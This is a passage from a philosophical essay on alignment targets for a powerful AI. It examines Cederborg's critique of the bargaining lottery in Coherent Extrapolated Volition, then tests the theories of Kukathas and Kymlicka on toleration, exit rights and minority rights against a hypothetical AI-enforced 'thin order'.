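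The imaginary lottery is meant to protect minorities. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and mildly prefer that the AI torment the other 49%. Without the lottery, the majority could outvote the minority. The lottery gives the majority a reason to compromise, because they could lose. The parliament also lets delegates concentrate their influence on what matters most to them. Arbital gives the example of animal-rights activists, who could protect animals if they cared intensely and most other people cared little.

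### Fanatics and heretics

The lottery also rewards cruelty, a flaw that went unnoticed for years. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) imagines a small group of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. The fanatics sincerely want this punishment, so their delegates will vote for it unless the other delegates offer them something they prefer to a small chance of getting it.

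The heretics' delegates have to treat that small chance as real. They can remove it only by agreeing to something the fanatics like, such as a lesser punishment that is certain. Cederborg argues that they would agree even if this punishment were horrific, because a clever enough AI could always devise a far worse one.

Yudkowsky accepted the argument. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, he calls it more than enough reason not to start from the lottery, and says that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV. He also gives a numerical example. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% want a heaven. The majority rate heaven at +1, hell at −100 and nothing at all at 0. To them, the lottery is worth:

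0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

Getting nothing is worth 0, so the majority would be better off with nothing than with the lottery. The 1% can therefore demand almost the entire future in exchange for not creating hell. This calculation gives only the worst deal the majority would accept, so they might hold out for more, but they would be bargaining from a terrible position.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases, on the assumption that half of heaven is worth half as much to the majority as all of it.

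| Size of the minority | How the majority rate what the minority want | Value of the lottery to the majority | Worst certain deal the majority would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (harmless) | 0.99 | 99% of heaven |
| 1% | −1 | 0.98 | 98% of heaven |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 | nothing, or very slightly worse |
| 1% | −10,000 | −99.01 | a hell rated −99 |
| 0.01% | −10,000 | −0.0001 | nothing, or very slightly worse |

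A harmless minority can claim at most its own 1% of the future, while an equally small minority that wants to create a hell can claim nearly all of it. The villagers' community would have far less bargaining power than the gunmen, only because the villagers don't want to hurt anyone.

Cederborg and Chi (2024) explain in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that the flaw did no harm in Bostrom's original proposal because the moral theories one person finds plausible rarely demand that other theories suffer. Among billions of people, however, some will want to hurt others.

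Perhaps very few people would still favour eternal torment once they had reflected on it and understood it properly, and CEV counts only what survives reflection. But a more extreme hell can make up for a smaller group, as the last row of the table shows. A better reason for optimism is that future minds might be capable of happiness as intense as the worst suffering. Hell would then be only as bad as heaven is good, and the 1% could claim no more than 2% of the future. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible. The advantage also doesn't require extreme fanaticism. Cederborg points out that someone who wants to inflict minor harm gets a minor concession.

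### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg traces the problem to individuals' lack of control over the preferences an AI adopts about them. In his example, billions of other people decide which preferences the AI will adopt about what should happen to an ordinary person called Steve. He proposes that the AI should count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule protects everyone else, so the fanatics keep their delegates but can no longer threaten anyone with hell.

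Yudkowsky had already proposed a different safeguard against a cruel majority. In his example on Arbital, 90% of people would happily keep artificial people as slaves, even after reflection. The people who helped build the AI could reject this result. The AI would then repeat the process without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If the builders rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. This plan might stop the slaveholders, but unlike Cederborg's rule, it relies on giving the builders a veto that nobody else has.

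The more obvious repair is to allow only changes that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that this would leave the AI with no options, because among billions of people someone will object to whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing. A fanatic who can't bear to see heretics go unpunished could block every decent outcome.

Cederborg's own rule depends on what counts as concern for someone's well-being. He thinks any common-sense reading would remove the threat of hell, and that seems right for fanatics who want heretics to suffer. It is less clear for an inquisitor who sincerely believes that pain will save the heretic's soul. The boy's case is harder still. The elders who chose his tutor may keep him ignorant because they love him and think the outside world would ruin him, so their preference would pass the test without his approval. Cederborg presents influence of this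 kind as necessary for a safe AI but does not claim that it is sufficient.

Powerful people may also refuse these terms. A reader commented on Arbital that if the goal is to avoid conflict over AI, people should have enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Giving everyone equal weight would sharply cut the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose support the project needs. The problem is worse with states that have large armies, because they will compare any agreement with what they could take by force. A government whose power depends on deciding what happens to its dissidents would be hard to persuade to accept Cederborg's rule.

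### Societies bargaining over a thin order

A thin order wouldn't carry out everyone's wishes, so fanatics couldn't use it to build a hell the way they do in Cederborg's story. The main danger to the journalist or the villagers is that the enforcer will let their own rulers hurt them. Real governments would also bargain from the power they have rather than from a lottery, and that favours the strong more than the cruel.

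But governments could still gain from cruelty. Suppose they are negotiating the list of rules before the enforcer exists, and one of them wants to drive out a minority. It offers to let the minority stay, under harsh restrictions, if the others drop minority rights from the list. The other governments care about those people and can't yet protect them, so they may accept. The persecuting government would have won a concession only because it was willing to do something worse, just as the fanatics do. Rawls avoids this by keeping outlaw states out of the agreement. Negotiators could also agree to a ban on grave abuse before the bargaining starts and refuse to trade it away.

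Cederborg's remedy is harder to transfer. If a society could act on a preference about one of its members only out of concern for that member or with the member's approval, most illiberal laws would be in doubt. A society with an official religion could hardly bar a woman from becoming a judge on the grounds that other people want judges to be believers. An order that applied the rule to every society would no longer be thin. A thin order could instead apply the rule only to the enforcer, which would then not hunt down a dissident or silence a critic just because a government asked it to. That would matter a great deal, because the enforcer is stronger than any police force. But it would not free the journalist, whose government has its own courts and prisons.

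## Freedom of association: Kukathas's liberal archipelago

Rawls and his cosmopolitan critics all want an agreement on justice, though they disagree about who should take part in it. Chandran Kukathas, a Malaysian-born political theorist, thinks a free society can do without one. He argues that people with opposed beliefs can live side by side if they let one another form and leave communities. He developed this theory in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *Cultural Toleration* (1997), and set it out most fully in his book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003).

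Kukathas would leave illiberal communities alone, almost regardless of how they treat their members, as long as those members are allowed to leave. This position seems to justify the thin order, but he also distrusts any power strong enough to enforce such an order, and his reasons apply to an AI at least as well as to a state.

### The argument from conscience

Kukathas makes toleration the basic liberal value, and he asks little of the people who practise it. *O arquipélago liberal* (1998), his essay outlining the theory, explains that they needn't respect or even understand their neighbours' customs, and can despise them as long as they put up with them. In a lecture printed in *Papers on Parliament* (1999), he adds that toleration has a point only where people find something insufferable, since nobody needs a principle to accept what they like.

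His argument for taking toleration so far goes roughly like this:

1. People will always disagree about how to live, and no authority has perfect access to the truth when they do.
2. Nobody should have to act against their conscience, that is, do what they believe to be wrong. This holds even if their conscience is mistaken.
3. People must therefore be free to join others who share their convictions and live by common rules. They must also be free to leave a community if they can't stay in good conscience.
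4. A community's authority over its members rests on their acquiescence, which means only that they go along with it. Its rules need not be just.
5. An outside authority that imposes its own view of justice on a community forces some of the members to act against their consciences.
6. No higher authority may therefore impose such a view. Toleration requires only that outsiders refuse to recognise any community's claim to keep someone who wants to go.

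Kukathas calls the right to leave inalienable. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan 2006) quotes him as also calling it the individual's "only fundamental right". In his view, any other right either follows from it or is granted by the community.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), a sympathetic libertarian account of the book, Kukathas thinks conscience matters most because it is "what we think should guide us". He doesn't claim that it always overrides greed or fear. The reviewer objects to giving a mistaken conscience the same protection, and cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that people who follow a mistaken conscience may still do wrong, unless they could not have known better. Kukathas could accept this and still deny that anyone else may force them to stop, but that is harder to accept when they are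 doing something to somebody else.

### The islands and the sea

Kukathas offers the archipelago as an alternative to older images of society, such as Plato's ship of state, which suggest that somebody has to be in charge. He describes a sea with many islands, almost all of which have their own rulers. Most of the inhabitants are there by chance. Some are content to stay, while others long to try their luck elsewhere, so ships are always crossing the water. There are conventions about conduct at sea and some powers to deal with pirates, but nobody commands the whole. Occasionally, someone convinced that the archipelago needs a commander tries to turn it into dry land.

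Kukathas's real-world model is international society, in which states answer to no higher authority and most don't recognise one another's right to hold citizens who want to leave. He particularly stresses the rule in refugee law that a state may not send people back to a place where they face persecution.

A liberal society can contain illiberal communities. Kukathas classes the Amish as an illiberal society because they don't tolerate dissent and restrict even what a household may own. A country is more liberal if it leaves them alone. By the same reasoning, a liberal empire can contain illiberal societies, and even the most liberal town can contain families run by tyrants.

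Kukathas's defense of these arrangements doesn't rest on the value of variety. Variety improves an orchestra, he says, but nobody wants a church whose members all follow different religions, and if some ways of life are worthless, we would be better off with fewer of them. In his view, cultures therefore have no claim to survive once their members lose interest. Unlike Will Kymlicka, he also opposes special rights for minorities to preserve their cultures. On his account, the elders in charge of the twelve-year-old boy's education can appeal to their consciences, but not to the value of keeping their culture alive.

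### The fisherman of Kelantan

Many liberals would say that the boy needs autonomy, the freedom and ability to examine and change his own aims. Kukathas denies that autonomy is so important. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review in the magazine *Policy*, describes his example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia. The fisherman knows little of the world beyond his own area and has little ability to evaluate his beliefs. But he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that it may be in such a man's interest to avoid challenges to his view of the world.

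He also doubts that people who praise autonomy live by it. In another passage that Fagan quotes, he says that many of the activities we cherish most come from "whimsy rather than reflection". If so, reflection would be an odd test of whether a fisherman's life deserves respect.

Kukathas goes further with the case of Fatima, which *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) discusses at length. Fatima lives in a village that expects her to be a wife and mother. She accepts this and doesn't want to live anywhere else. Nobody forbids her to leave, though she may not know she could. Kukathas says she is free because she hasn't rejected the life she has.

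The fisherman is a good counterexample to the claim that an unexamined life isn't worth living, but he is an easy case because nobody has set out to keep him ignorant. Baccarini and Perhat offer a harder one. A judge named Meghan convicts a defendant according to her best judgment, unaware that an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence. She thinks she is following her conscience, but the agency has in effect decided the verdict.

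The boy is in Meghan's position, with his tutor in the role of the agency. A defender of Kukathas could reply that every upbringing leaves things out, and that no parent gives a child all the evidence about every religion. That's true, and it makes teaching hard to distinguish from manipulation. But a tutor that deflects a child's questions to keep him from thinking about other societies is clearly manipulating him. It is hard to object to this on Kukathas's theory, because the theory accepts people's convictions regardless of how they formed.

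### What he openly accepts

In a passage from 2002 that Baccarini and Perhat quote, Kukathas acknowledges that his liberal order could contain female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and the physical oppression of women. He doesn't think his position entitles parents to kill their children, but he admits that it leaves many vulnerable people, especially children, "at the mercy of their groups".

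This is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. Baccarini and Perhat report that the 1992 article reinforces the right to leave with prohibitions on slavery and physical coercion. Anyone who holds a girl down and cuts her is physically coercing her. Perhaps Kukathas means to forbid only coercion that keeps people from leaving. That would make the two passages consistent, but the prohibition would then protect people much less than it first appears to.

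Elsewhere Kukathas is less absolute than his critics suggest. He writes that subjects' acceptance of an authority creates no presumption in favour of tolerating it whatever the consequences. He says that questions about "humanitarian" intervention in another society have no definitive answer. In Papers on Parliament he says that tolerance requires us to put up with difference, "not criminality or irresponsibility". But in none of these remarks does he say whose idea of a crime should count, which an outsider would need to know before stopping a mutilation that the local law permits.

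### Two arguments against a protector

Why not give somebody the job of stopping the worst abuses? Kukathas has two main answers.

Kukathas's first argument is that the protector is as fallible as the people it corrects. When a community and a state disagree about what is right, the state's opinion has no special authority, even though the state can impose it by force. In a chapter reprinted on a blog in 2011, he argues that a liberal state's decisions about what to tolerate mostly reflect who holds power there: "Might always comes clothed in the philosophy of right." He also points to the long record of state interventions that failed. One example, which he mentions in his lecture, is Australia's "stolen generations", Aboriginal children taken from their families for assimilation by officials who thought they were protecting them.

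The reviewer in *Policy* answers that this record is a reason for caution but doesn't show that intervention is never justified. That seems right to me, and the objection can go further, since elders and husbands are fallible too.

 If everyone involved can be wrong, fallibility alone doesn't tell us whom to trust with a child.

An AI might make fewer mistakes of fact than any government, which would help with false accusations. It wouldn't settle whether a believer in the wrong religion ought to be a judge, because the two sides can agree on all the facts and still disagree. People disagree much less about grave abuse. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Baccarini and Perhat quote, observes that people have always punished and taken revenge on one another in much the same ways, with pain, captivity, hunger and mutilation, and infers that these things are bad everywhere. He also discusses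 critics who regretted that the end of smallpox in India had left the goddess Sittala Devi without a purpose, though her worshippers had prayed to her because they didn't want smallpox. An enforcer that stopped only torture and killing would need to be right about very little that people seriously dispute.

Kukathas's second argument is that concentrated power is the greater danger to dissenters. A cruel community harms its own members, some of whom can escape to another community, but a cruel central power can leave dissenters nowhere to go. His main historical example in Papers on Parliament is the Huguenots, the Protestants of Catholic France. The Edict of Nantes gave them legal protection in 1598. The crown then gradually reduced that protection and billeted soldiers in Protestant homes until the families converted. In 1685 it revoked the edict and forbade the Huguenots to leave. Kukathas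 thinks the motive was political unity more than theology.

Dissenting communities do better where power is divided. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and Kukathas remarks that a case of Yoder against Moscow was never plausible. The example supports him, but the parents won a case about how much their children would learn, so it would reassure a dissenting community's elders more than its children.

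Kukathas says in his own essay that small communities may find dissent harder to tolerate than large ones do, which is also a problem for this argument. If so, breaking up a large power may leave dissidents under less tolerant rulers. People who can move will gain from having many small powers to choose from, but those who can't will be stuck with the local one, which may be worse than the power it replaced.

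### Whose conscience?

Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience, but argue that his scheme fails to protect it. They imagine Meliha, who lives in a closed community where women have no rights except the right to leave. Unlike Fatima, she hates her life and thinks her community's beliefs are morally outrageous. She stays because she doesn't know that anywhere else exists. If she found out, the journey might kill her, and her upbringing has left her unable to cope with life outside. Although nobody is forcing her to stay, she lives in a way that her conscience rejects.

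Kukathas replies that people can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by leaving. "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom", he writes in a passage quoted in Mises Review. If your employer raises your wages, you lose more by resigning, but you are still just as free to resign. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's prospects are miserable because of her community's deliberate policies. Unlike the employer, who makes staying more attractive, the community has made her unfit to live anywhere else.

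He also replies that the majority may sincerely believe it is wrong to teach girls about other ways of life, and that a state that makes them do it violates their consciences to satisfy someone else's. Kukathas thinks that when consciences conflict like this, the two sides should separate.

But the two sides aren't asking for the same thing, because Meliha wants to decide how she lives and the majority want to decide it for her. Cederborg drew a similar line when he proposed that an AI should discount hostile preferences about other people. Baccarini and Perhat ask why, if conscience entitles the majority to keep Meliha ignorant, it doesn't also entitle them to stop her from leaving. They might sincerely believe that leaving would damn her. And if they think people in neighbouring societies are sinning, why wouldn't conscience entitle them to intervene there too?

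Kukathas's best answer is probably the distinction he draws in the 1998 essay between honouring a principle and promoting it. He wants people to honour freedom of conscience by not violating it themselves, which doesn't commit them to spreading it as widely as possible. An enforcer that leaves Meliha's community alone hasn't forced anyone to do anything. This explains why outsiders might hold back, but not why her community has done nothing wrong, because the elders also have a duty to honour her conscience and they have made sure she can't act on it.

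Some of Kukathas's critics are close to him politically. In *Cultural Diversity and Liberal Society*, Ratnapala defends a minimal state from a classical liberal position and argues that freedom of choice is more basic than freedom of conscience. People who must obey an elder or a custom can believe what they like, but if they can't act on their beliefs, their freedom of conscience "will be defeated in practice". Ratnapala doesn't conclude that the state should widen everyone's choices, so on his view Meliha would have a right against interference but no right to an education or to help to leave.

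### Members who never chose

Kukathas reports in *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism* that Barry would let groups depart from liberal norms only if they are voluntary associations of free adults. A monastery might qualify, but a community that raises children does not, so Barry wants the state to oversee the children's education and protect women's rights within families. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that the right to leave fails girls in particular, because the communities they have most reason to leave often do the most to make leaving unthinkable. Fagan similarly thinks that some communities of women effectively have no option to leave.

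Kukathas asks that members acquiesce in their communities and never claimed that they choose them. He quotes Rawls's remark that no society can literally be a scheme that people enter voluntarily. Citizens of liberal democracies didn't choose their countries either, so if being born into a community made its authority illegitimate, Barry's liberal state would be illegitimate too.

That is a fair reply about adults, but a young child's acquiescence means little because she is too young to refuse. Somebody has to have authority over her, and Kukathas gives it to her parents and their community because he trusts the state less. The reviewer in Policy agrees that a free society should tolerate illiberal associations, but proposes a small exception that would let the state "exit the child" if parents refuse necessary medical care. Ratnapala makes a similar exception for cruelty, limited to acts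 that are self-evidently wrong.

Kukathas would object that every exception reflects somebody's values. In *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism* he argues that any limit on toleration rests on particular cultural commitments, which have "no particular theoretical warrant" from a multicultural point of view. But his own rule that people must be free to leave is also a commitment that some cultures reject. If he insists on that rule anyway, he can't dismiss a rule against mutilating children merely because some communities disagree with it.

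### The prisoner, the convert and the village

Taken literally, Kukathas's theory might protect the jailed journalist better than Rawls's. If no authority may stop a person from leaving, a government that locks up a critic for six years has violated his one fundamental right, and it should at least let him go abroad. But a jailed thief could claim the same right, so someone has to decide which prisoners are dissidents, and Kukathas names nobody who could.

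Kukathas offers less to the woman who left her faith. He would count her as free because she is allowed to leave, however much she loses by leaving. He treats property disputes as a separate matter, to be settled case by case. He thinks fundamental rights can't settle the terms of a separation, because the two sides disagree about what is fundamentally right. In practice, this leaves the terms of her separation to the family court that has already ruled against her.

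The believer who wants to be a judge has no right to a place on the official courts. A society that was liberal in Kukathas's sense would tolerate her community setting up its own authority, and she might then judge the community's internal disputes. Her own society may well refuse to tolerate this, and nobody is allowed to force it to.

The villagers need a right to stay, since the gunmen are already willing to let them leave. The attack plainly violates the mutual toleration that Kukathas asks of communities, so his theory condemns it. But the theory gives the villagers no reliable rescuer, because the archipelago has some powers to deal with pirates who operate between islands, and these gunmen stayed on their own island.

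### Can an archipelago have an enforcer?

Kukathas says that the world he describes, in its pure form, has "literally, no political regime". He calls it anarcho-multiculturalism and admits that it is very unlikely to exist. An order with an irresistible AI above every society looks like the opposite of this world. Kukathas thinks the possibility of resisting power, wherever it lies, keeps it under control, but nobody could resist the enforcer. His test of legitimacy also couldn't be applied to it, because people show that they accept an authority by staying when they could go elsewhere, and no island would be beyond the enforcer's reach.

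Kukathas does leave some room for large powers, since he treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and allows that an empire can be liberal. The political philosopher Michael Walzer objected that a society held together by toleration alone would be something like an empire, dominated by whoever built it. Kukathas replies that most countries began in much the same way, built by elites against the will of many inhabitants. That may be historically accurate, but it does little to reassure people who are about to come under such rule.

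Whether the enforcer could do nothing except guarantee the right to leave depends largely on what "guarantee" means. Kukathas asks outsiders to refuse to recognise a community's claim over people who want to leave, and asks that there be somewhere that will take them. Societies can do both without a sovereign, by sheltering people who escape and refusing to send them back. But this doesn't help people whose rulers won't let them out. The Huguenots needed someone to stop the French crown from holding them, and guaranteeing exit from every society requires a power that can overrule every ruler.

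A power that enforced the right to leave would have to decide how old children must be to leave on their own, whether debtors may go, which prisoners count as dissidents and what a departing wife may take with her. Each decision would change some society's criminal or family law. Baccarini and Perhat find the same problem in the philosopher Michael Otsuka's egalitarian version of the archipelago, which requires even theocracies to educate children well enough to make an informed choice about where to live. A theocracy's rulers have good reason to refuse, since their way of life might not survive such an education. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that only a central power could make them comply, and ask how this arrangement would differ from a liberal state that tolerates many kinds of community.

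The answer depends on how much the guarantee covers. If the enforcer only requires societies to let any adult leave who asks to, it is sovereign over one question, which is still far from liberal government. If it also guarantees schooling and a decent life elsewhere, it starts to govern. Kukathas would reject the larger guarantee, and even the smaller one creates the kind of authority he fears, because a system that can force every society to let people leave can also stop them from leaving. The French crown promised never to revoke the Edict of Nantes, but did so after 87 years.

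This is mainly an argument against building an enforcer. If one already exists, refusing to help Meliha leave doesn't make its power any less concentrated. A narrow mandate might still make abuses of that power easier to notice. Kukathas prefers federations to unitary states because they divide power, so he would presumably object less to several systems that had to agree before any of them could act. But they might fail to agree, and then some people would still be unable to leave.

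## Internal restrictions and external protections: Kymlicka's minority rights

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, agrees with Kukathas that outsiders should seldom force an illiberal community to change, but disagrees with most of Kukathas's reasons. Kymlicka thinks that people have a basic interest in being able to question the way they live, that a community wrongs its members if it stops them, and that minorities often have a claim to special rights. He defends these views in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), which is mainly about what he calls national minorities. These are peoples such as the Québécois, the Catalans and American Indian tribes, who had functioning societies in their own territory before a larger state absorbed them, usually without their consent.

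### Why freedom needs a culture

Kymlicka tries to derive group rights from individual freedom, though many liberals suspect that such rights come at the expense of individuals. As Peetush (2003) explains in *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations*, he starts from the idea that people can be wrong about what makes a life good, so they need to be able both to live by their convictions and to revise them. This requires options that are meaningful to them. Kymlicka thinks people get these from their societal culture, which has a shared language, is usually based in one territory, and covers most of life, from schools and newspapers to work and government. A woman who rejects her parents' religion, for example, may still want to keep her language and country and have room to live differently within them.

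Kymlicka then appeals to equality. No state can be neutral about culture, because it has to choose the language of its schools, its internal borders and its public holidays. These choices support the majority's culture automatically. A minority can lose its culture because the majority outvotes it or outbids it for land, a disadvantage its members did not choose. The majority's culture would not be a fair replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kymlicka ties people's self-respect to the respect that others show their group, and thinks it is very hard to give up one's own culture.

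This argument supports some group rights and rules out others. External protections, such as a group's right to run its own schools or reserve land for its members, shield the group from the decisions of the larger society. Internal restrictions, such as a ban on heresy, are limits a group places on its own members' freedom to question or leave its ways. Kymlicka thinks liberals should support external protections that make groups more equal and reject internal restrictions on basic civil and political liberties. If a culture matters because it gives people choices, its leaders can't use its importance to justify taking those choices away.

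Minorities need external protections because a government can weaken them without violating anyone's individual rights. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) describes three ways to do this: encouraging settlers to move into the minority's homeland, redrawing internal borders so that the minority no longer controls a district, and making the majority's language the only official one. Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, expected the Métis to be "swamped by the influx of settlers". Human rights can even help the settlers. Ethnic Russians in the Baltic republics defended their settlement as an exercise of the right to move freely within the Soviet Union.

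The same thing could happen under a thin order. A government that wanted the threatened village's land might not need gunmen. It could pay thousands of settlers to move in, let them outvote the villagers, and teach the village children in the settlers' language. None of this would violate a short list of individual rights, and if the list included freedom of movement, the enforcer would protect the settlers' right to move in. Adding minority rights to the list would not easily solve the problem, because minorities differ in size, history and aims. Kymlicka observes that international declarations tend to offer either trivial rights, such as a right to maintain one's culture, or vague ones, such as a right to self-determination. He would rather let each country work out its own terms and have an impartial international body check that it negotiates and keeps them fairly.

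### Rules that do both jobs

Some rules both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its members. Suppose a tribe forbids its members to sell land to outsiders. Without this rule, richer outsiders could buy up the territory one plot at a time. But under the rule, a member who wants to move to the city can't sell her land at the best price, and she may struggle to borrow money if outside lenders can't take the land as security. Kymlicka's theory can allow the rule because selling land to outsiders is not a basic civil or political liberty, and the member can still speak, vote and change her religion.

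Peetush thinks this defence misses the tribe's own reasons. He quotes Aboriginal writers who regard the land as part of themselves, so that selling it would be like selling an arm. The tribe wants the rule so that it can live by a particular relationship with the land and pass it on, not to keep its members' options open. Peetush argues that if a culture earns protection only by supporting individual choice, a people with this outlook may not qualify. Kymlicka could reply that such a people may promote their view of the land as long as members are free to reject it. Peetush responds that this reply rests on toleration, which is not the value from which Kymlicka derived minority rights.

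Membership rules raise a harder problem. In 1939 the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, adopted an ordinance that granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member who had married a Navajo man, raised her children on the reservation, but they could not vote in tribal elections or inherit her home. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected her lawsuit without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 requires tribes to give people the equal protection of their laws, but the court held that federal courts can hear claims against tribes under the act only from people in detention. Martinez had to take her complaint to the tribe's own institutions.

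A small tribe needs to limit its membership, or intermarriage could gradually give outsiders control of its land. But it could do this with a rule that treats men and women alike, such as requiring two member parents or a childhood on the reservation. The shortage of land doesn't explain why only fathers should count. This suggests applying Kymlicka's distinction to mixed rules by asking whether a less restrictive rule would protect the group just as well. A defender of the ordinance could answer that descent through the father is part of the culture it protects. On Kymlicka's view this defence fails, because a rule that protects a custom from members who dispute it is an internal restriction.

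Kukathas (1997), in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, a review of Kymlicka's book, points out that some groups restrict their members because they have no other protection. If a few families leave or stop following the customs, the others have less reason to continue, and the group may dissolve into the surrounding society. He compares these restrictions to rules against defection. If he is right, better external protections might reduce the demand for internal restrictions, since a community with secure land and its own schools has less to fear when one member defects. Its leaders would also lose their best excuse for the restrictions. But some leaders have other motives, and Kymlicka warns that people who claim to speak for a group's traditions may only be protecting their own position.

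### Peace between groups without freedom inside them

Rawls cited the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians as a partial precedent for his decent society. *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance* (Kymlicka 1996) uses the same history to argue that religious groups can live in peace for centuries while none of them lets its own members dissent.

The Muslim Ottomans conquered large Christian and Jewish populations in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. From 1456 until the empire collapsed during the First World War, they recognised three non-Muslim communities, or millets: the Greek Orthodox, the Armenian Orthodox and the Jews. Each millet governed itself within limits under a patriarch or chief rabbi, with its own courts, schools and family law. Its members were not the Muslims' equals. They paid special taxes in place of military service, wore distinctive dress, needed a licence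 to build a new church, and could not seek converts.

Kymlicka calls the system "a federation of theocracies". Everyone had to belong to a community, and no community recognised a right to dissent. The Muslims did not try to suppress Judaism, but they punished fellow Muslims for heresy (questioning orthodox doctrine) and apostasy (abandoning the faith). The Jewish and Christian communities also limited their members' freedom of conscience.

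Kymlicka thinks this history undermines one of Rawls's arguments for individual liberty. Rawls wrote that after the Wars of Religion in Europe, individual rights were the only alternative to endless civil strife, but the Ottomans had found another. If the aim is only to stop Catholics and Protestants from killing each other, giving each church power over its own members may be enough. In Kymlicka's view, an argument for protecting a heretic from her own church has to appeal to her interest in judging for herself what her church taught her.

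The same reasoning applies to a thin order. An enforcer concerned only with peace between societies would have had little reason to object to the millets, and would have no reason to object to a world of theocracies that never fought. The journalist and the woman who left her faith would suffer even though the order was working as designed. Any obligation to them would have to rest on some purpose besides peace.

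Some liberal democracies contain small-scale versions of the same arrangement. Kymlicka reports that the Pueblo have denied housing benefits to members who converted to Protestantism, and that tribal governments are not subject to the US Bill of Rights. Parents among the Amish, the Hutterites and some other sects in Canada and the United States also have the right to take their children out of school early. The parents worry that with a broader education, their children might want to leave the community.

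### Who may impose liberal principles

In 1856 the Ottoman rulers sided with liberal reformers and told the non-Muslim communities to adopt more democratic constitutions. Some communities became more liberal on paper in the following decades, but the reformers were a small minority and the patriarchs stayed in power.

Kymlicka calls the Pueblo's treatment of converts a violation of liberal principles, but he does not favour this kind of pressure from above. He separates the question of which minority rights are just from the question of whether liberals may impose their answer on people who reject it. He complains that liberals have become more reluctant to impose liberalism on foreign countries but more willing to impose it on national minorities, and he thinks they should be reluctant in both cases.

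Kukathas reports three reasons Kymlicka gives against imposing liberalism. Foreign states and national minorities are both distinct political communities with a claim to govern themselves. People often experience liberalism imposed by force as aggression or colonial paternalism. Institutions that outsiders impose tend not to last. An enforcer would change only the third reason. It could keep a liberal constitution in place indefinitely, even if few people supported it, but it would then be governing the society.

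In a passage quoted in *Justifying supranational responses to the anti-constitutionalist challenge* (Körtvélyesi and Majtényi 2020), Kymlicka says that a national minority that rules illiberally acts unjustly, and that liberals "have a right, and a responsibility, to speak out". He thinks outsiders should mainly support reformers inside the group, because changes that begin there last longest. They can also strengthen international bodies that protect human rights. Unlike Rawls, he accepts incentives for liberal reform, and gives the example of former communist countries that liberalised because they wanted to join the European Community.

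Kymlicka reserves force for gross and systematic violations of human rights, such as slavery or genocide. Between criticism and force, he would decide case by case. The factors he lists in the essay on the millets include how severe the violations are, how widely the group's members accept the restrictions, whether dissenters can leave, and whether the larger society has made promises to the group. It is hard to judge from outside how widely members accept the restrictions, since a community that punishes heresy may look united only because the heretics keep quiet.

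Kymlicka also asks whose court should hear a dissident's complaint. American liberals usually assume that the Supreme Court should review what tribes do to their members. But that court upheld the conquest and dispossession of those tribes, and no Indian had ever sat on it. Kymlicka says that many Indian leaders accept the rights in the US constitution but refuse to answer to "the court of their conquerors". Congress passed the 1968 Indian Civil Rights Act despite vocal opposition from most Indian groups.

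Kymlicka suggests that the tribe's own courts should hear such complaints first, with an appeal to an international court that both sides regard as fair. The international court would also check whether the United States was keeping its treaties with the tribe. He reports that many Indian leaders would accept scrutiny of their human rights record on this condition. The Canadian and American governments have refused to give any international body this power over them.

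An enforcer could make both governments submit to such a court, but the tribes might not trust it. If a few rich countries built the enforcer, and it only investigated how illiberal societies treat their members, those societies would have good reason to see it as one more court of the conquerors. It would have a better claim to impartiality if it also protected them from their powerful neighbours.

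### Kukathas's objections and the best replies

Kymlicka gives national minorities a right to govern themselves but expects immigrants to integrate, with some help and some exemptions, because most immigrants chose to move. He also thinks liberals have much more right to enforce individual liberties within newly arrived immigrant groups than within national minorities. In his 1997 review, Kukathas argues that this distinction can't justify such different treatment. Enslaved Africans did not choose to go to America, refugees rarely choose to flee, and children go where their parents take them. Some members of national minorities could easily join the majority but choose not to.

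Kukathas also argues that Kymlicka's distinction between national minorities and immigrant groups misclassifies some groups. The Chinese in Malaysia descend from immigrants, but they have their own schools, newspapers and businesses. The Ngarrindjeri, an Aboriginal people of South Australia, have lost most of their institutions and have had to relearn their own traditions. If having a societal culture makes a group a national minority, the Chinese qualify more clearly than the Ngarrindjeri. He adds that once a state attaches rights to a category, groups have an incentive to redescribe themselves to fit it.

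The best reply is probably to admit that the line is rough and consider its purpose. The Ngarrindjeri have few institutions left because of colonisation, which is not a good reason to give them fewer rights. Kymlicka's 1998 essay also treats refugees, guest workers, the Roma and the descendants of slaves as groups with different needs, so he doesn't have to fit every group into one of two categories. But the more he relies on individual circumstances, the more power he gives to whoever assesses them. Under a thin order, someone would have to decide which groups could claim protection, just as someone would have to decide which groups count as Rawls's peoples.

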